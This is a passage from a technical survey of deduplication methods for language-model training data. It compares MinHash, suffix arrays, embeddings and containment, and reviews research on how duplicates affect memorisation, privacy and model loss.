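The largest test used models with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. With D4, the model reached the baseline's final perplexity after about 20% fewer updates, on average. At the end of training, its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was about 2 percentage points higher than the baseline's. Each result comes from a single run.

Both models were trained on text already deduplicated with MinHash, so the test measures a gain beyond MinHash. But it compares all of D4 with random selection, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from removing semantic duplicates and how much from removing typical documents.

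In smaller runs, Tirumala and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens to compare SemDeDup alone, the removal of typical documents alone, and D4, which combines the two. All three gave lower perplexity than random selection on instructions with answers. D4 lowered it most, especially when the pool contained four times as much text as the model needed. No method was consistently best on individual sets of non-web text. These runs are the paper's clearest evidence that semantic deduplication can help after MinHash.

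That conclusion depends on how thorough the MinHash step was. Tirumala and colleagues used 20 bands with one hash value each. By the banding formula, even a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.1 then has an 88% chance of becoming a candidate, so a later check must have determined how strict the step was, but they don't report its threshold. The step evidently left many near-duplicates. Some of the surviving pages about Californian companies appear to differ mainly in the company's name and date of incorporation. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that a more aggressive MinHash step would remove more templates and might make SemDeDup less necessary, so the gain from using embeddings could be smaller after a thorough MinHash pass than it was in their experiment.

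The D4 paper also tested repeating data when text is limited. Two passes over 20 billion tokens selected by D4 gave a perplexity of 13.85 on instructions, compared with 14.19 for one pass over 40 billion random tokens and 14.37 for two passes over 20 billion random tokens. Selecting documents with D4 therefore helped more than having twice as much distinct text. For any single selection method, however, new text was usually at least as good as repeated text, and nearly five passes over D4's selection gave worse results than new random text.

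### Higher perplexity on web text

D4 and the other two methods raised perplexity on held-out text from C4 and Common Crawl but lowered it elsewhere. To find out why, Tirumala and colleagues embedded the test documents and searched for the training document closest to each.

Web test documents were closer to the training data than those from books or subtitles. In C4, the documents with the closest neighbours had the lowest perplexity before selection and the largest increase after it. Tirumala and colleagues infer that these documents were easy to predict because the training set contained similar ones, and became harder when D4 removed them. A model trained on every copy of a template can predict another page from that template very well, which lowers its perplexity without making the model more useful. The wedding-design filler that Lee and colleagues found 61 times in C4's validation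 set would lower a model's perplexity in this way.

Across their training runs, models with better perplexity on web text tended to have slightly lower accuracy on the 16 tasks, while those with better perplexity on instructions tended to have higher accuracy. This supports their explanation, although the runs differed only in selection method and random seed, so the pattern may not hold for other changes to a model. The higher web perplexity may also reflect a real loss, because D4 deliberately removes typical pages, and some of them contain ordinary writing instead of templates. That loss would matter to a developer who wants a model of typical web text.

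### The cost of embeddings

Tirumala and colleagues spent about 888 GPU-hours embedding 400 billion tokens for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Training needed 20% fewer updates, which saved about 4,300 GPU-hours, or about 3,400 after subtracting the embedding time. They treated the clustering time as negligible because it took about a day on one machine with 96 CPU cores.

The cost of embedding depends on the size of the pool, whereas the saving depends on the cost of training. Running a model on one token takes roughly 2 arithmetic operations per parameter, and training takes roughly 6. Let m be the number of parameters in the embedding model, N the number in the trained model, D the number of training tokens and R the share of the pool that the developer keeps. The pool then contains D/R tokens, and the cost of embedding as a share of training is

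2m(D/R) / (6ND) = m / (3NR)

With a 125-million-parameter embedding model and R = 0.25, the formula gives these shares:

| Parameters in the trained model | Embedding cost as a share of training |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 133% |
| 1.3 billion | 13% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5% |

In practice, the 888 GPU-hours were about 4% of the GPU time used for training, partly because small models often use GPUs less efficiently. Embedding can take more GPU time than deduplication saves when training a small model, but it adds little to the total for a large one. The same cleaned corpus can also be used to train several models.

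The computation used for embedding is harder to recover when the pool is much larger than the training set. *DataComp-LM* included SemDeDup in its comparison of ways to select web text. One of its standard tasks is to choose 138 billion training tokens for a 6.9-billion-parameter model from a pool of 7.85 trillion. By the formula above, embedding that whole pool with a 125-million-parameter model would take about a third as much computation as the training. Developers could reduce this by filtering the pool before embedding it.

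### A test on manufacturing text

In *ManufactuBERT*, Armingaud and Besançon (2025) applied SemDeDup to a much smaller corpus. They used a classifier to select about 21 million documents on manufacturing from FineWeb, whose developers had deduplicated each snapshot separately. They then ran MinHash and SemDeDup, which together removed about 80% of the documents.

They used the corpus to continue training RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words and is used mainly to classify text or extract information. On FabNER, which tests recognition of technical terms in manufacturing abstracts, the model trained on deduplicated data needed 35% fewer steps to match the final score of the model trained without deduplication. Deduplication itself used some energy, which reduced the saving to about 33%. Final scores differed much less. With deduplication, the average on six tests of recognising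 technical terms rose from 82.45 to 82.63, and the average on a set of general language tests fell from 81.84 to 81.78.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SemDeDup, because one model's training data went through both MinHash and SemDeDup and the other's went through neither. MinHash may account for much of the gain, since the same page could appear in many FineWeb snapshots. But MinHash probably left some near-duplicates for SemDeDup to remove, because with 20 bands of 20 hashes it would match only about 21% of pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8.

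Armingaud and Besançon ran two further tests that each isolated a single change. They had represented each document by the average embedding of its 512-token chunks. In the first test, they deduplicated the chunks separately instead, which took more computation but did not improve results on FabNER. In the second, they applied the remaining steps of D4 to the deduplicated corpus, keeping the 75% of documents farthest from their centroids, and again found no gain. Both tests used one task and a shorter training run, so they are weak evidence about large language models. The second test does suggest that removing typical documents isn't always useful, since in a specialised corpus these may be the documents that the classifier was meant to find.

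At this scale, SemDeDup used only about 1.5 kWh, nearly all of it to compute embeddings, compared with about 1.1 kWh for MinHash.

### Choosing an embedding model

Two documents count as similar only if the embedding model places them close together, and different models respond to different features. Tirumala and colleagues noticed that OPT's embeddings depended heavily on how a document ended. Pages that closed with the same sales phrase or email address tended to fall into one cluster. This helps find templated pages, which often share an ending, but it could also group unrelated articles that have the same footer.

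Tirumala and colleagues therefore tried two models trained specifically to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. These models read only the first 256 or 384 tokens of each document. They led to better results than OPT in runs with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but at 6.7 billion, OPT did better than the smaller sentence model. Both sentence models caused D4 to remove too many long documents, perhaps because they had learned from short texts. Averaging the embeddings of several chunks didn't solve the problem.

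NVIDIA now advises against using general models such as OPT and GPT to embed documents and recommends sentence-embedding models instead. Its default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is from the same family as the model that did worse than OPT in the largest D4 run. NVIDIA gives no experimental evidence for this advice, so developers with many long documents have reason to test both kinds of model.

Li and colleagues at Meituan compared four newer embedding models for *CuraWeb* in 2026. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, judge pairs of documents with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 1, then checked how well each embedding model's scores agreed with its judgements. Jina-v3 gave too much weight to the beginnings of documents, and more than 40% of its high-scoring pairs weren't duplicates. The team chose embeddinggemma-300m, whose scores followed GPT-4o's judgements most consistently. The same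 cosine similarity meant different things for different models, so a threshold tuned for one model can't safely be used with another.

### Weighted votes instead of one threshold

Even with the best of the four models, many close pairs were false matches. Li and colleagues were particularly concerned about technical documents, which can have similar embeddings because they share specialised terms. They therefore replaced the single threshold with a voting system. Each match adds points to a document's score according to how similar the two documents are, and the program removes the document if its score reaches 10.

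| Cosine similarity | Points | False matches with one threshold | False matches with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

The program removes a document with two matches at 0.955, which scores 10, but keeps one with four matches at 0.91, which scores 8. No single match scores high enough to remove a document, so the program normally keeps a document with only one close copy. The exception is when the two are in the same batch and meet a strict threshold, which the program applies first. Voting therefore mainly reduces large groups, such as the salary calculators for individual US states. Like the frequency-based rule of Wang and colleagues, it is less likely to remove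 texts with few copies.

Voting lowered the false-match rate at every level of similarity, but more than a fifth of the matches were still false. Errors are probably related, because a document that shares technical vocabulary with one paper is likely to share it with many others. Li and colleagues argue that the chance of a mistake falls exponentially as the number of required matches grows, which would be true if errors were independent. In that case, two matches with similarity between 0.99 and 1.00 would both be false only 14% of the time, compared with the observed 28%.

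In the full pipeline, MinHash left 7.97 billion documents, and the semantic step reduced them by 19%, to 6.42 billion. Because the semantic step ran on documents that MinHash had kept, the 19% measures only its additional removals. Li and colleagues describe many of the removed documents as templated pages or later captures of the same page that fell just below the MinHash threshold, so much of the extra material consisted of near-duplicates rather than paraphrases.

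The step also removed a disproportionate share of the technical documents that voting was meant to protect. Documents on science, technology, engineering and mathematics fell from 25.1% of the corpus to 19.5%. Combined with the total counts, these shares imply that the step removed about 37% of such documents and only 13% of the rest. Some of the removed documents may have been real duplicates, such as calculators and conversion tables, but the figures don't show how many.

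Li and colleagues also trained models with 3 billion parameters to test the effect of deduplication. The model without semantic deduplication scored lower throughout training. They describe this in the text as removing only the semantic step, but the caption to the results describes a comparison between exact and semantic deduplication. If the weaker model also lacked MinHash, the semantic step may explain only part of the difference. They didn't train a model on a corpus deduplicated with a single threshold, so whether voting improves the trained model remains untested.

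## What each method catches and misses

Document hashes, suffix arrays, MinHash and embeddings each define a duplicate differently, so they often give different results for the same pair of texts. The table applies a typical version of each method to seven invented pairs. The document hash uses normalised text, and the suffix array needs a match of at least 50 tokens. MinHash uses FineWeb's settings of five-word shingles and 14 bands of 8, and the percentages are the chances of a match from the banding formula. The embedding results shown are only the most likely ones, since the actual results depend on the embedding model and the threshold.

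| Pair | Document hash | Suffix array | MinHash (Jaccard similarity) | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 600-word page crawled twice with identical text | Match | Match | 100% (1.00) | Match |
| A 600-word article under two different 40-word site headers | Miss | Finds the article | 99.8% (0.88) | Probable match |
| Two 100-word template pages with three different names | Miss | Miss | 69% (0.73) | Probable match |
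| A 504-word article and a 2,004-word page that quotes all of it | Miss | Finds the article | 0.02% (0.25) | Probable miss |
| A text and its paraphrase | Miss | Miss | About 0% (near 0) | Match if the threshold is loose enough |
| A text and its translation | Miss | Miss | About 0% (near 0) | Match only with a multilingual model |
| Two different 300-word theorems that differ in six words | Correctly keeps both | May cut shared wording | 95% false match (0.82) | Probable false match |

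Every method matches the repeat crawl, because identical texts have the same hash value, signature and embedding. Hashing needs the least computation.

A new header changes the hash of the whole document, so exact document matching misses the pair. But the header affects only 40 of the 636 shingles in each version, so MinHash almost always finds it. A suffix array finds the article, but cutting it out leaves a page with only a header. The embedding should change little unless the model reads only the opening of each page, where the header makes up more of the text.

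The three names on the template pages split the fixed wording into four runs of about 24 words, or roughly 32 tokens, each too short for the suffix array to catch. MinHash often misses the pair because the pages are short. Embeddings work better because a different name barely changes what the page is about.

All three methods that compare wording miss paraphrases. If an editor replaces every fifth word, 80% of the words are unchanged, but every five-word shingle contains a replaced word, so the Jaccard similarity falls to 0. Embeddings can still match the two versions, but a threshold loose enough to catch paraphrases may also match separate texts on the same subject, such as the shoe advertisements that SemDeDup removed from C4. A translation may share only names and numbers with its original, and even embeddings will probably miss it if the embedding model was trained mostly on English.

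MinHash can falsely match two texts that differ only in a few important words. Suppose two theorems in an encyclopedia of mathematics have identical entries, except that one says "greatest" in six scattered places where the other says "smallest". The entries share 266 of their 296 shingles, so MinHash is more likely to match them than the two template pages, although the theorems are the pair worth keeping. Changing the threshold can't solve this, because Jaccard similarity depends on how many words differ and not on how much those words matter.

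### Short texts inside long ones

The quoted article shows a more general weakness of Jaccard similarity. The article has 500 shingles, all of which occur among the 2,000 shingles of the longer page. The two documents therefore share 500 shingles out of 2,000, and

J = 500/2,000 = 0.25

When a page contains a whole article, the Jaccard similarity between the two is the ratio of their sizes, so the article must make up 80% of the page to reach 0.8. If it makes up 25%, FineWeb's banding matches about one such pair in 4,700, and the 450 bands of 20 that Lee and colleagues used match about four in 10 billion. A suffix array finds the article easily because the shared text is an unbroken passage far longer than 50 tokens.

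A better measure for such cases is containment, which Broder defined alongside Jaccard similarity in 1997:

C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The article's containment in the page is 1, while the page's containment in the article is 0.25. BFF, the n-gram filter from *DataComp-LM*, measures something similar, so its result depends on which document it processes first. If it processes the long page first, it deletes the whole article, because all of the article's 13-grams are already recorded. If it processes the article first, it deletes only the quoted paragraphs from the page, because only a quarter of the page's 13-grams are already recorded.

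Containment also helps find test questions inside long web pages. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing every training document that contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-grams of any evaluation item, however long the document was.

A containment test can find overlap that remains after MinHash, as *Wieszcz-XIX* shows. MinHash had removed only 418 of the 298,102 Polish documents, or 0.14%. The developer then set aside a random 1% of the remaining documents as a test set and measured what share of each document's five-word shingles occurred anywhere in the training text. Of these 2,944 documents, 51 had at least 90% of their shingles in the training text. The developer moved every document with at least 50% back to the training set and repeated the test until no document in the test set reached that threshold. The three rounds moved 180 documents, or about 6% of the sample.

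The worst of these were second copies of newspaper issues and books that two libraries had scanned, rather than short texts inside longer ones. The newspaper copies had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just below the 0.8 threshold. Two documents of equal length at that similarity share 86% of their shingles, so they pass a containment threshold of 50%. The test also compared each document with the whole training set, so the matching shingles could come from many different documents. The 6% therefore doesn't measure how many documents lie inside a single other one, but it does indicate that MinHash had left far more repetition than its 0.14% suggested.

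### How far the methods overlap

Lee and colleagues compared their two methods on C4: NearDup, which uses MinHash, and ExactSubstr, which uses a suffix array. Of the training examples that NearDup removed, 77% contained at least one 50-token passage that ExactSubstr also found elsewhere in the dataset. The other 23% probably include many templated pages, in which names and dates interrupt the shared text.

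The methods overlap less than this figure suggests. A single 50-token match may cover only a tenth of an average C4 document. ExactSubstr also marked more than twice as large a share of C4 as NearDup did. If the documents NearDup removed were of average length, more than half of the text ExactSubstr marked was in documents NearDup kept.

Exact matching leaves many near-duplicates. Dolma's developers had removed exact duplicates with a single Bloom filter, but *DataComp-LM* found that MinHash would remove another 36% of the non-empty documents. On DataComp-LM's own corpus, which had been deduplicated with BFF, MinHash would remove 85%, probably in large part because BFF had run separately on 100 shards.

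False matches like the two theorems also occur in practice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built *MATHPILE*, a corpus of about 9.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, and ran MinHash on each source with 450 bands of 20 hashes. They found 83,716 duplicates in Wikipedia, mainly because they had collected several historical versions of the same articles. MinHash also flagged many near-duplicates in ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, but these were distinct lemmas, proofs or definitions, so the team kept all 23,839 ProofWiki entries. Exempting a whole source is simple, but it also keeps any real duplicates there.

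One research team tried suffix arrays but rejected them. The method removed templated text, but it also deleted common phrases such as "Questions:" and left documents without needed context. This suggests checking samples from each source before applying one rule to a whole corpus, especially where documents follow a fixed format.

### Tests against labelled duplicates

To measure a method's errors, researchers need a collection whose duplicates they already know. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real duplicates, and recall is the share of real duplicates that the method flags. The documentation of the open-source library text-dedup, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, gives both for a labelled set of research papers from the CORE archive. MinHash had 94.6% precision and 94.5% recall, while SimHash had 90.1% precision and 69.6% recall.

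MinHash does much worse when copies differ more. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* introduced NEWS-COPY, a dataset of 27,210 articles from historical American newspapers. For the test data, student annotators grouped every front-page article from four randomly chosen days in 1930, 1955 and 1974. They could feasibly look for every copy of a wire story because these stories go out of date quickly and most copies appear within a day or two. The annotators counted two articles as duplicates if they came from the same original, however much an editor had shortened them or text-recognition software had garbled them. Separate reports of the same event and updated versions with new information didn't count. On a sample of 8,512 pairs, annotators agreed 98.1% of the time.

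Duplicate pairs in the test set had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23 with five-word shingles, and 31% shared no run of 15 words. FineWeb's MinHash banding would match about one in 9,000 pairs with a similarity of 0.23.

The study scores each method on this test with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the method's groups agree with the annotators' groups. Here, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The study doesn't report precision and recall for each method on this test.

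| Method | Both test years | 1930 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| Exact Jaccard similarity | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Embeddings trained on duplicate articles | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
| The same embeddings, then a second model to check close pairs | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |
| General sentence embeddings | 70.0 | – | – |

The MinHash version used only ten hash functions, which makes its similarity estimates very rough, but computing the similarity exactly raised the score by only 1.3 points. The low scores came mostly from badly scanned text. Exact Jaccard similarity scored about 7 points below the trained embeddings on the cleaner 1974 articles, compared with 41 points below on those from 1930. Most web text has no scanning errors, so the 1974 results are probably the better guide to it.

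General sentence embeddings scored below MinHash, so the better results came from training a model to recognise duplicates, using newspaper articles much like those in the test. *RETSim* reports that another embedding model trained to find near-duplicates was more accurate than both MinHash and general text embeddings. SemDeDup normally uses a general embedding model, so neither result is evidence that it finds near-duplicates better than MinHash does.

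In a sample of 50 pairs that the trained embeddings wrongly matched, 48 were separate reports of the same event, such as two agencies' accounts of a fatal fire in Colorado. In a sample of 50 duplicate pairs they missed, 24 involved an article with a large part missing, so embeddings also have difficulty when one text contains another. Another 16 involved very poor scans.

The researchers then applied the same model to RealNews, where they had no labels. With the settings tuned on the old newspapers, MinHash flagged 40 times as many pairs as the embeddings, many of them false, so they switched it to ten-word shingles and a threshold of 0.8. MinHash then found 30,844 groups of duplicates, while the embeddings found 323,913. The researchers inspected samples of the groups that only one method had found, and 44% of those from MinHash and 20% of those from the embeddings were false. These percentages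 don't give overall precision, because they leave out the groups that both methods found.

In the *LSHBloom* accuracy test on scientific articles with added duplicates, methods that looked for repeated paragraphs flagged too many unique articles as duplicates. Methods that counted n-grams they had already seen missed many duplicates at high thresholds and made many false matches at low ones, though their best results were close to MinHash's.

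*FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured how many near-duplicates banding misses because it doesn't compare every pair. Comparing every pair of signatures from 3 million Common Crawl documents took five days and identified every document with an estimated similarity of at least 0.7 to another. An IBM pipeline that uses banding found 92% of these near-duplicates in two hours, while other search methods found between 51% and 82%. Banding therefore loses few of the pairs that meet its definition of a duplicate. Losses were larger on NEWS-COPY because many real duplicates didn't meet that definition.

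### DataComp-LM's comparison of pipelines

Labelled tests measure whether a method finds duplicates, but not whether removing them improves a language model. *DataComp-LM* tested this by training models on differently deduplicated versions of the same text. In the smallest comparison, it started with 76 billion tokens of filtered web text, applied one or more deduplication methods, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 28 billion tokens of the result. Each model's score is its average over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

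| Methods | Text removed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24.7 |
| Exact matching | 13% | 26.0 |
| MinHash | 18% | 25.6 |
| Suffix array | 33% | 26.6 |
| BFF | 26% | 26.8 |
| Exact matching and MinHash | 24% | 25.0 |
| Exact matching and suffix array | 36% | 26.2 |
| MinHash and suffix array | 37% | 26.3 |
| All except BFF | 41% | 26.8 |

Every deduplicated version scored higher than the original text, but the differences between methods are too small to rank them. Exact matching and MinHash together scored lower than either alone, which is more likely to be chance than a real effect. According to the project, the gap between suffix arrays and MinHash is within the normal variation between runs.

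MinHash removed 18% of the text and the suffix array removed 33%, but together they removed only 37%. Adding MinHash to the suffix array therefore removed 4 percentage points more, while adding the suffix array to MinHash removed 19 more. The suffix array alone would have removed roughly four fifths of the text that MinHash deleted.

The project next compared BFF with MinHash followed by suffix arrays, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. For these runs, it deduplicated a tenth of its Common Crawl pool, then kept the documents a quality classifier rated highest. The table shows the main BFF setting, with a minimum of 13 tokens.

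| Training tokens | Pipeline | Shards | MMLU | Average of 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 billion | BFF | 32 | 28.7 | 40.5 |
| 138 billion | MinHash and suffix array | 16 | 29.1 | 40.8 |
| 276 billion | BFF | 10 | 44.3 | 45.3 |
| 276 billion | MinHash and suffix array | 16 | 44.4 | 45.5 |

BFF scored lower than the other pipeline each time, but by no more than 0.4 points. The two pipelines used different numbers of shards, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Because the scores were so close, the project chose BFF, which was much easier to run on more than 10 TB of text. The project also estimated that the full pool would yield 3.8 trillion training tokens with BFF in the larger runs, compared with 3.2 trillion with the other pipeline.

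### Running methods in sequence

Developers often run several methods in turn, starting with the one that needs the least compute. Hashing removed two thirds of the documents in *Olmo 3*, for example, so the pipeline had far fewer MinHash signatures to compute. Later steps can find what earlier ones missed, such as an article under a new header or a quotation inside a longer page. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that models scored lower when their training text was deduplicated with MinHash alone than when it also went through a Bloom filter.

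False matches accumulate as well, because each step can delete text that the others would have kept. If three steps wrongly removed 1%, 2% and 3% of the unique text they received, 5.9% of it would be gone at the end. Developers can limit this by using a later method to check earlier matches rather than to delete more text. A pair then has to pass both tests, so false matches become rarer, but more real duplicates survive. FineWeb's banding finds 92% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. If a check then wrongly rejected 5% of the pairs found, the pipeline would catch only 87%.

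*Deduplication of Scholarly Documents using Locality Sensitive Hashing and Word Embeddings* (Gyawali, Anastasiou and Knoth, 2020) combines the structural similarity of research papers with the meaning of their words. On NEWS-COPY, checking close pairs with a second model raised the score from 91.5 to 93.7, but that model must read both texts in a pair together, which takes much more computation than comparing two stored embeddings. Even the embeddings alone took almost 12 hours on one GPU for 10 million articles, while MinHash took less than 4 hours, mostly on a CPU.

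An extra deduplication step doesn't always improve the trained model. *DataComp-LM* tried SemDeDup on about 100 million documents, removing 25%, and the model trained on the rest did worse. The paper suggests that the choice of embedding model may be the cause, but it didn't test others because of the computation required. In its smallest comparison, exact matching, MinHash and suffix arrays together removed 41% of the text, and the model trained on the rest scored 26.8. Using BFF instead gave the same score after removing 26%, which left 11 billion more of the original 76 billion tokens.

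## What duplicates do to a trained model

Benchmark scores differ little between deduplication pipelines, but these averages can obscure some effects of duplicates. A model trained on a passage many times may reproduce it word for word. Repeated text can also make the model worse at predicting new text.

### Copying training text

In 2021, Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The first trained on the original C4, the second on C4 after NearDup removed near-duplicate documents, and the third on C4 after ExactSubstr removed repeated passages. Each model made about two passes, or epochs, over its data. Each then generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. The researchers counted a token as copied if it was part of a run of 50 tokens that also occurs in the training data.

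| Training data | Copied tokens after one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| C4 after NearDup | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| C4 after ExactSubstr | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one epoch, the model trained on the original data copied about one token in 52, while the two trained on deduplicated data copied one in 529 and one in 725. NearDup had removed only about 3% of the documents, so a small number of heavily repeated pages probably caused most of the copying. A second epoch raised the rate in both deduplicated models, as expected when a model sees every passage twice. The rate fell in the original model for no obvious reason, and each figure comes from a single model.

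The models copied more when prompted. Lee and colleagues gave them the first 32 tokens of a document and compared their continuation with the real one. If the document had duplicates in the training data, the original model produced a near-copy of the real continuation more than 40% of the time. The deduplicated models also continued documents with duplicates more accurately than those without. The models may have memorised some of these documents, but templated text is also easier to guess.

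Much of the copied text was harmless, and some copying is useful, for example when a model quotes a public figure or answers a factual question from memory. Deduplication doesn't distinguish these cases from a leaked phone number. It also leaves one copy of most texts in the corpus, so developers need other methods to remove passwords and medical records.

### How copying grows with the number of copies

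An attacker can try to recover training data by having a model write a large amount of text and then using a statistical test to pick out the parts that came from the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how duplicates affect both steps. They used models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on C4 or on another web corpus, OpenWebText.

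Kandpal et al. (2022) counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data and how often the models generated it. On average, a sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy. If the models had reproduced text in proportion to its frequency, the sequence with ten copies would have appeared only ten times as often.

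Larger models reproduced more text at every number of copies. Doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled the rate of reproduction, while doubling the number of copies increased it eightfold, although both double how often the model sees a passage. The type of text may explain part of the difference. Kandpal and colleagues relied on copies already in the corpus, and passages with many copies are often boilerplate, which may be easier for a model to reproduce.

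Kandpal and colleagues avoid this problem in their test of deduplication by comparing two models that Lee and colleagues had trained, one on the original C4 and one on C4 deduplicated with ExactSubstr. They generated a million texts with each model. The first reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data and the second reproduced 68,090, a reduction of about 95%.

Deduplication had less effect on the second step of the attack, which is recognising training text. The researchers scored three tests for this on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All three were close to guessing on text that occurred only once in the training data. On the deduplicated model, the scores of two tests fell from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The third test, which compares the model's perplexity on a text with another model's, barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.87. An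 attacker would therefore obtain much less training text from the deduplicated model but could still recognise it fairly reliably using the third test.

Kandpal and colleagues counted only exact copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that near-duplicates may account for some of the memorisation that researchers attribute to exact copies. In its search for near-duplicates of 2,000 sequences from The Pile, 10% of the sequences with 32 exact copies also had more than 32 near-duplicates. For those sequences, a count of exact copies would miss over half of the closely related text. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only sequences that had exact copies themselves.

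Near-duplicates also weaken differential privacy, a form of training that limits how much any single document can affect the model. Kandpal and colleagues point out that many similar documents can still have a large combined effect.

### Perplexity and leaked validation texts

Removing duplicates did not make Lee and colleagues' models worse at predicting ordinary text. All three had similar perplexity on the full C4 validation set and on the validation texts that had no duplicates. On English Wikipedia, ExactSubstr lowered perplexity by almost 3 points. Smaller models trained with different random seeds varied by about 1 point, so the improvement may be real, although the comparison used only one model of each kind.

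The original model did better on only one group, the validation texts with a near-duplicate in the training data. These made up 4.6% of C4's validation set and 14.4% of RealNews's. They also affected the published results of earlier models, as these perplexities show:

| Model | Validation set | All texts | Near-duplicate in training data | No near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | LM1B | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
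| GROVER-XL | RealNews | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

Transformer-XL's overall perplexity was about 8% lower than its perplexity on new text. Some of the gap probably arises because duplicated texts are often templates, which are easy to predict. But the C4 models differed only in their training data, and the one trained on the original dataset still had an advantage on these texts, so leakage must have contributed. A developer who chooses between models by validation perplexity may therefore favour the one that memorises more.

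### Repeating a small part of the data many times

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how repetition affects loss on new text. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of these tokens came from text that appeared once, and the other 10% came from a smaller pool repeated many times. The pool could contain a billion tokens repeated 10 times, 100 million repeated 100 times, or 10 million repeated 1,000 times.

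Repetition did the most damage at intermediate repeat counts. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when about 100 million tokens were repeated 100 times. Its loss rose almost to that of a model with 340 million parameters, even though nine tenths of its training text was not repeated. Repeating a large pool a few times or a tiny pool thousands of times did less harm.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model uses much of its capacity to memorise the repeated text. A large pool repeated a few times is too big to memorise, and a tiny one takes little capacity. A medium-sized pool can be memorised, but this takes capacity away from learning general patterns. In support of this, they found that the damage peaked when the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero, a sign of memorisation.

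Repetition especially harmed the model's ability to copy from its prompt. The researchers measured loss on a paragraph from *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens came from the repeated pool, the most harmful number of repeats made the model perform on this test like one a third of its size. On ordinary text, the same setting reduced the model's effective size by at most 15%.

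*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* traces part of the harm from repeated data to induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same continuation will follow. Repetition weakened this behaviour more than the rise in ordinary loss would suggest. Loss on ordinary text may therefore understate the harm to tasks that require a model to use information from its prompt.

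Further training on new text did not fully repair the damage. After this training, a model first trained on repeated data did worse than one first trained on unique data, and worse even than one trained from scratch on the new text.

### Repeating the whole corpus a few times

Repetition did much less harm when Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated an entire training set instead of a small part. They trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs on 44 billion tokens from C4. Its validation loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

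The amount of distinct text can't explain why the two experiments gave such different results. In Hernandez and colleagues' worst case for the 800-million-parameter model, 90.1 billion of the 100 billion training tokens were distinct. Training for four epochs did far less damage, even though only 25% of the tokens were distinct.

One difference is the number of repetitions. A model can memorise a small pool of documents in 100 passes, but it can't memorise most of a large corpus in four. The other is that repeating everything equally preserves the corpus's proportions, while repeating some documents 100 times and showing the rest once gives the model a distorted sample of the language. Web duplicates are closer to this second case, because most pages have few copies and some templates have thousands.

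Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models and fitted a formula for the value of repeated text. If a corpus has U unique tokens and the model repeats it R times after the first epoch, the repeated training is worth as much as one epoch over D′ new tokens, where

D′ = U + U R\* (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

The constant R\*, which controls how quickly repetition loses its value, was estimated at about 15. Four epochs (R = 3) are then worth 3.7 epochs of new text, and 16 epochs are worth 10.5. Further repetition can never raise the total above 16 epochs of new text. These results help explain why developers can repeat documents on purpose. In the D4 experiment, for example, two passes over selected text gave better results than one pass over random text.

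In this formula, extra epochs can become worthless but never harmful. In practice they can raise the loss, and Muennighoff and colleagues noted that their formula greatly underestimated it for models trained for 44 epochs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty for overfitting, which occurs when a model fits its training text at the expense of new text. The simplest version of their formula is

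L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P R N/U

Here N is the number of parameters, and the other letters, except U and R, are constants fitted to training runs. The first three terms come from the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used 2022 formula that predicts loss from model size and the number of training tokens. They count repeated tokens as new. The last term adds the penalty, which grows with the number of repetitions and model size and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases.

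The ratio R N/U helps explain why the same number of epochs can be safe in one setting and harmful in another. It is about 0.6 for the 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. It is 12.6 for a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten epochs on 500 million tokens, one of the settings Lovelace and colleagues tested. Large models usually train on many more tokens than they have parameters, so they are closer to the first case.

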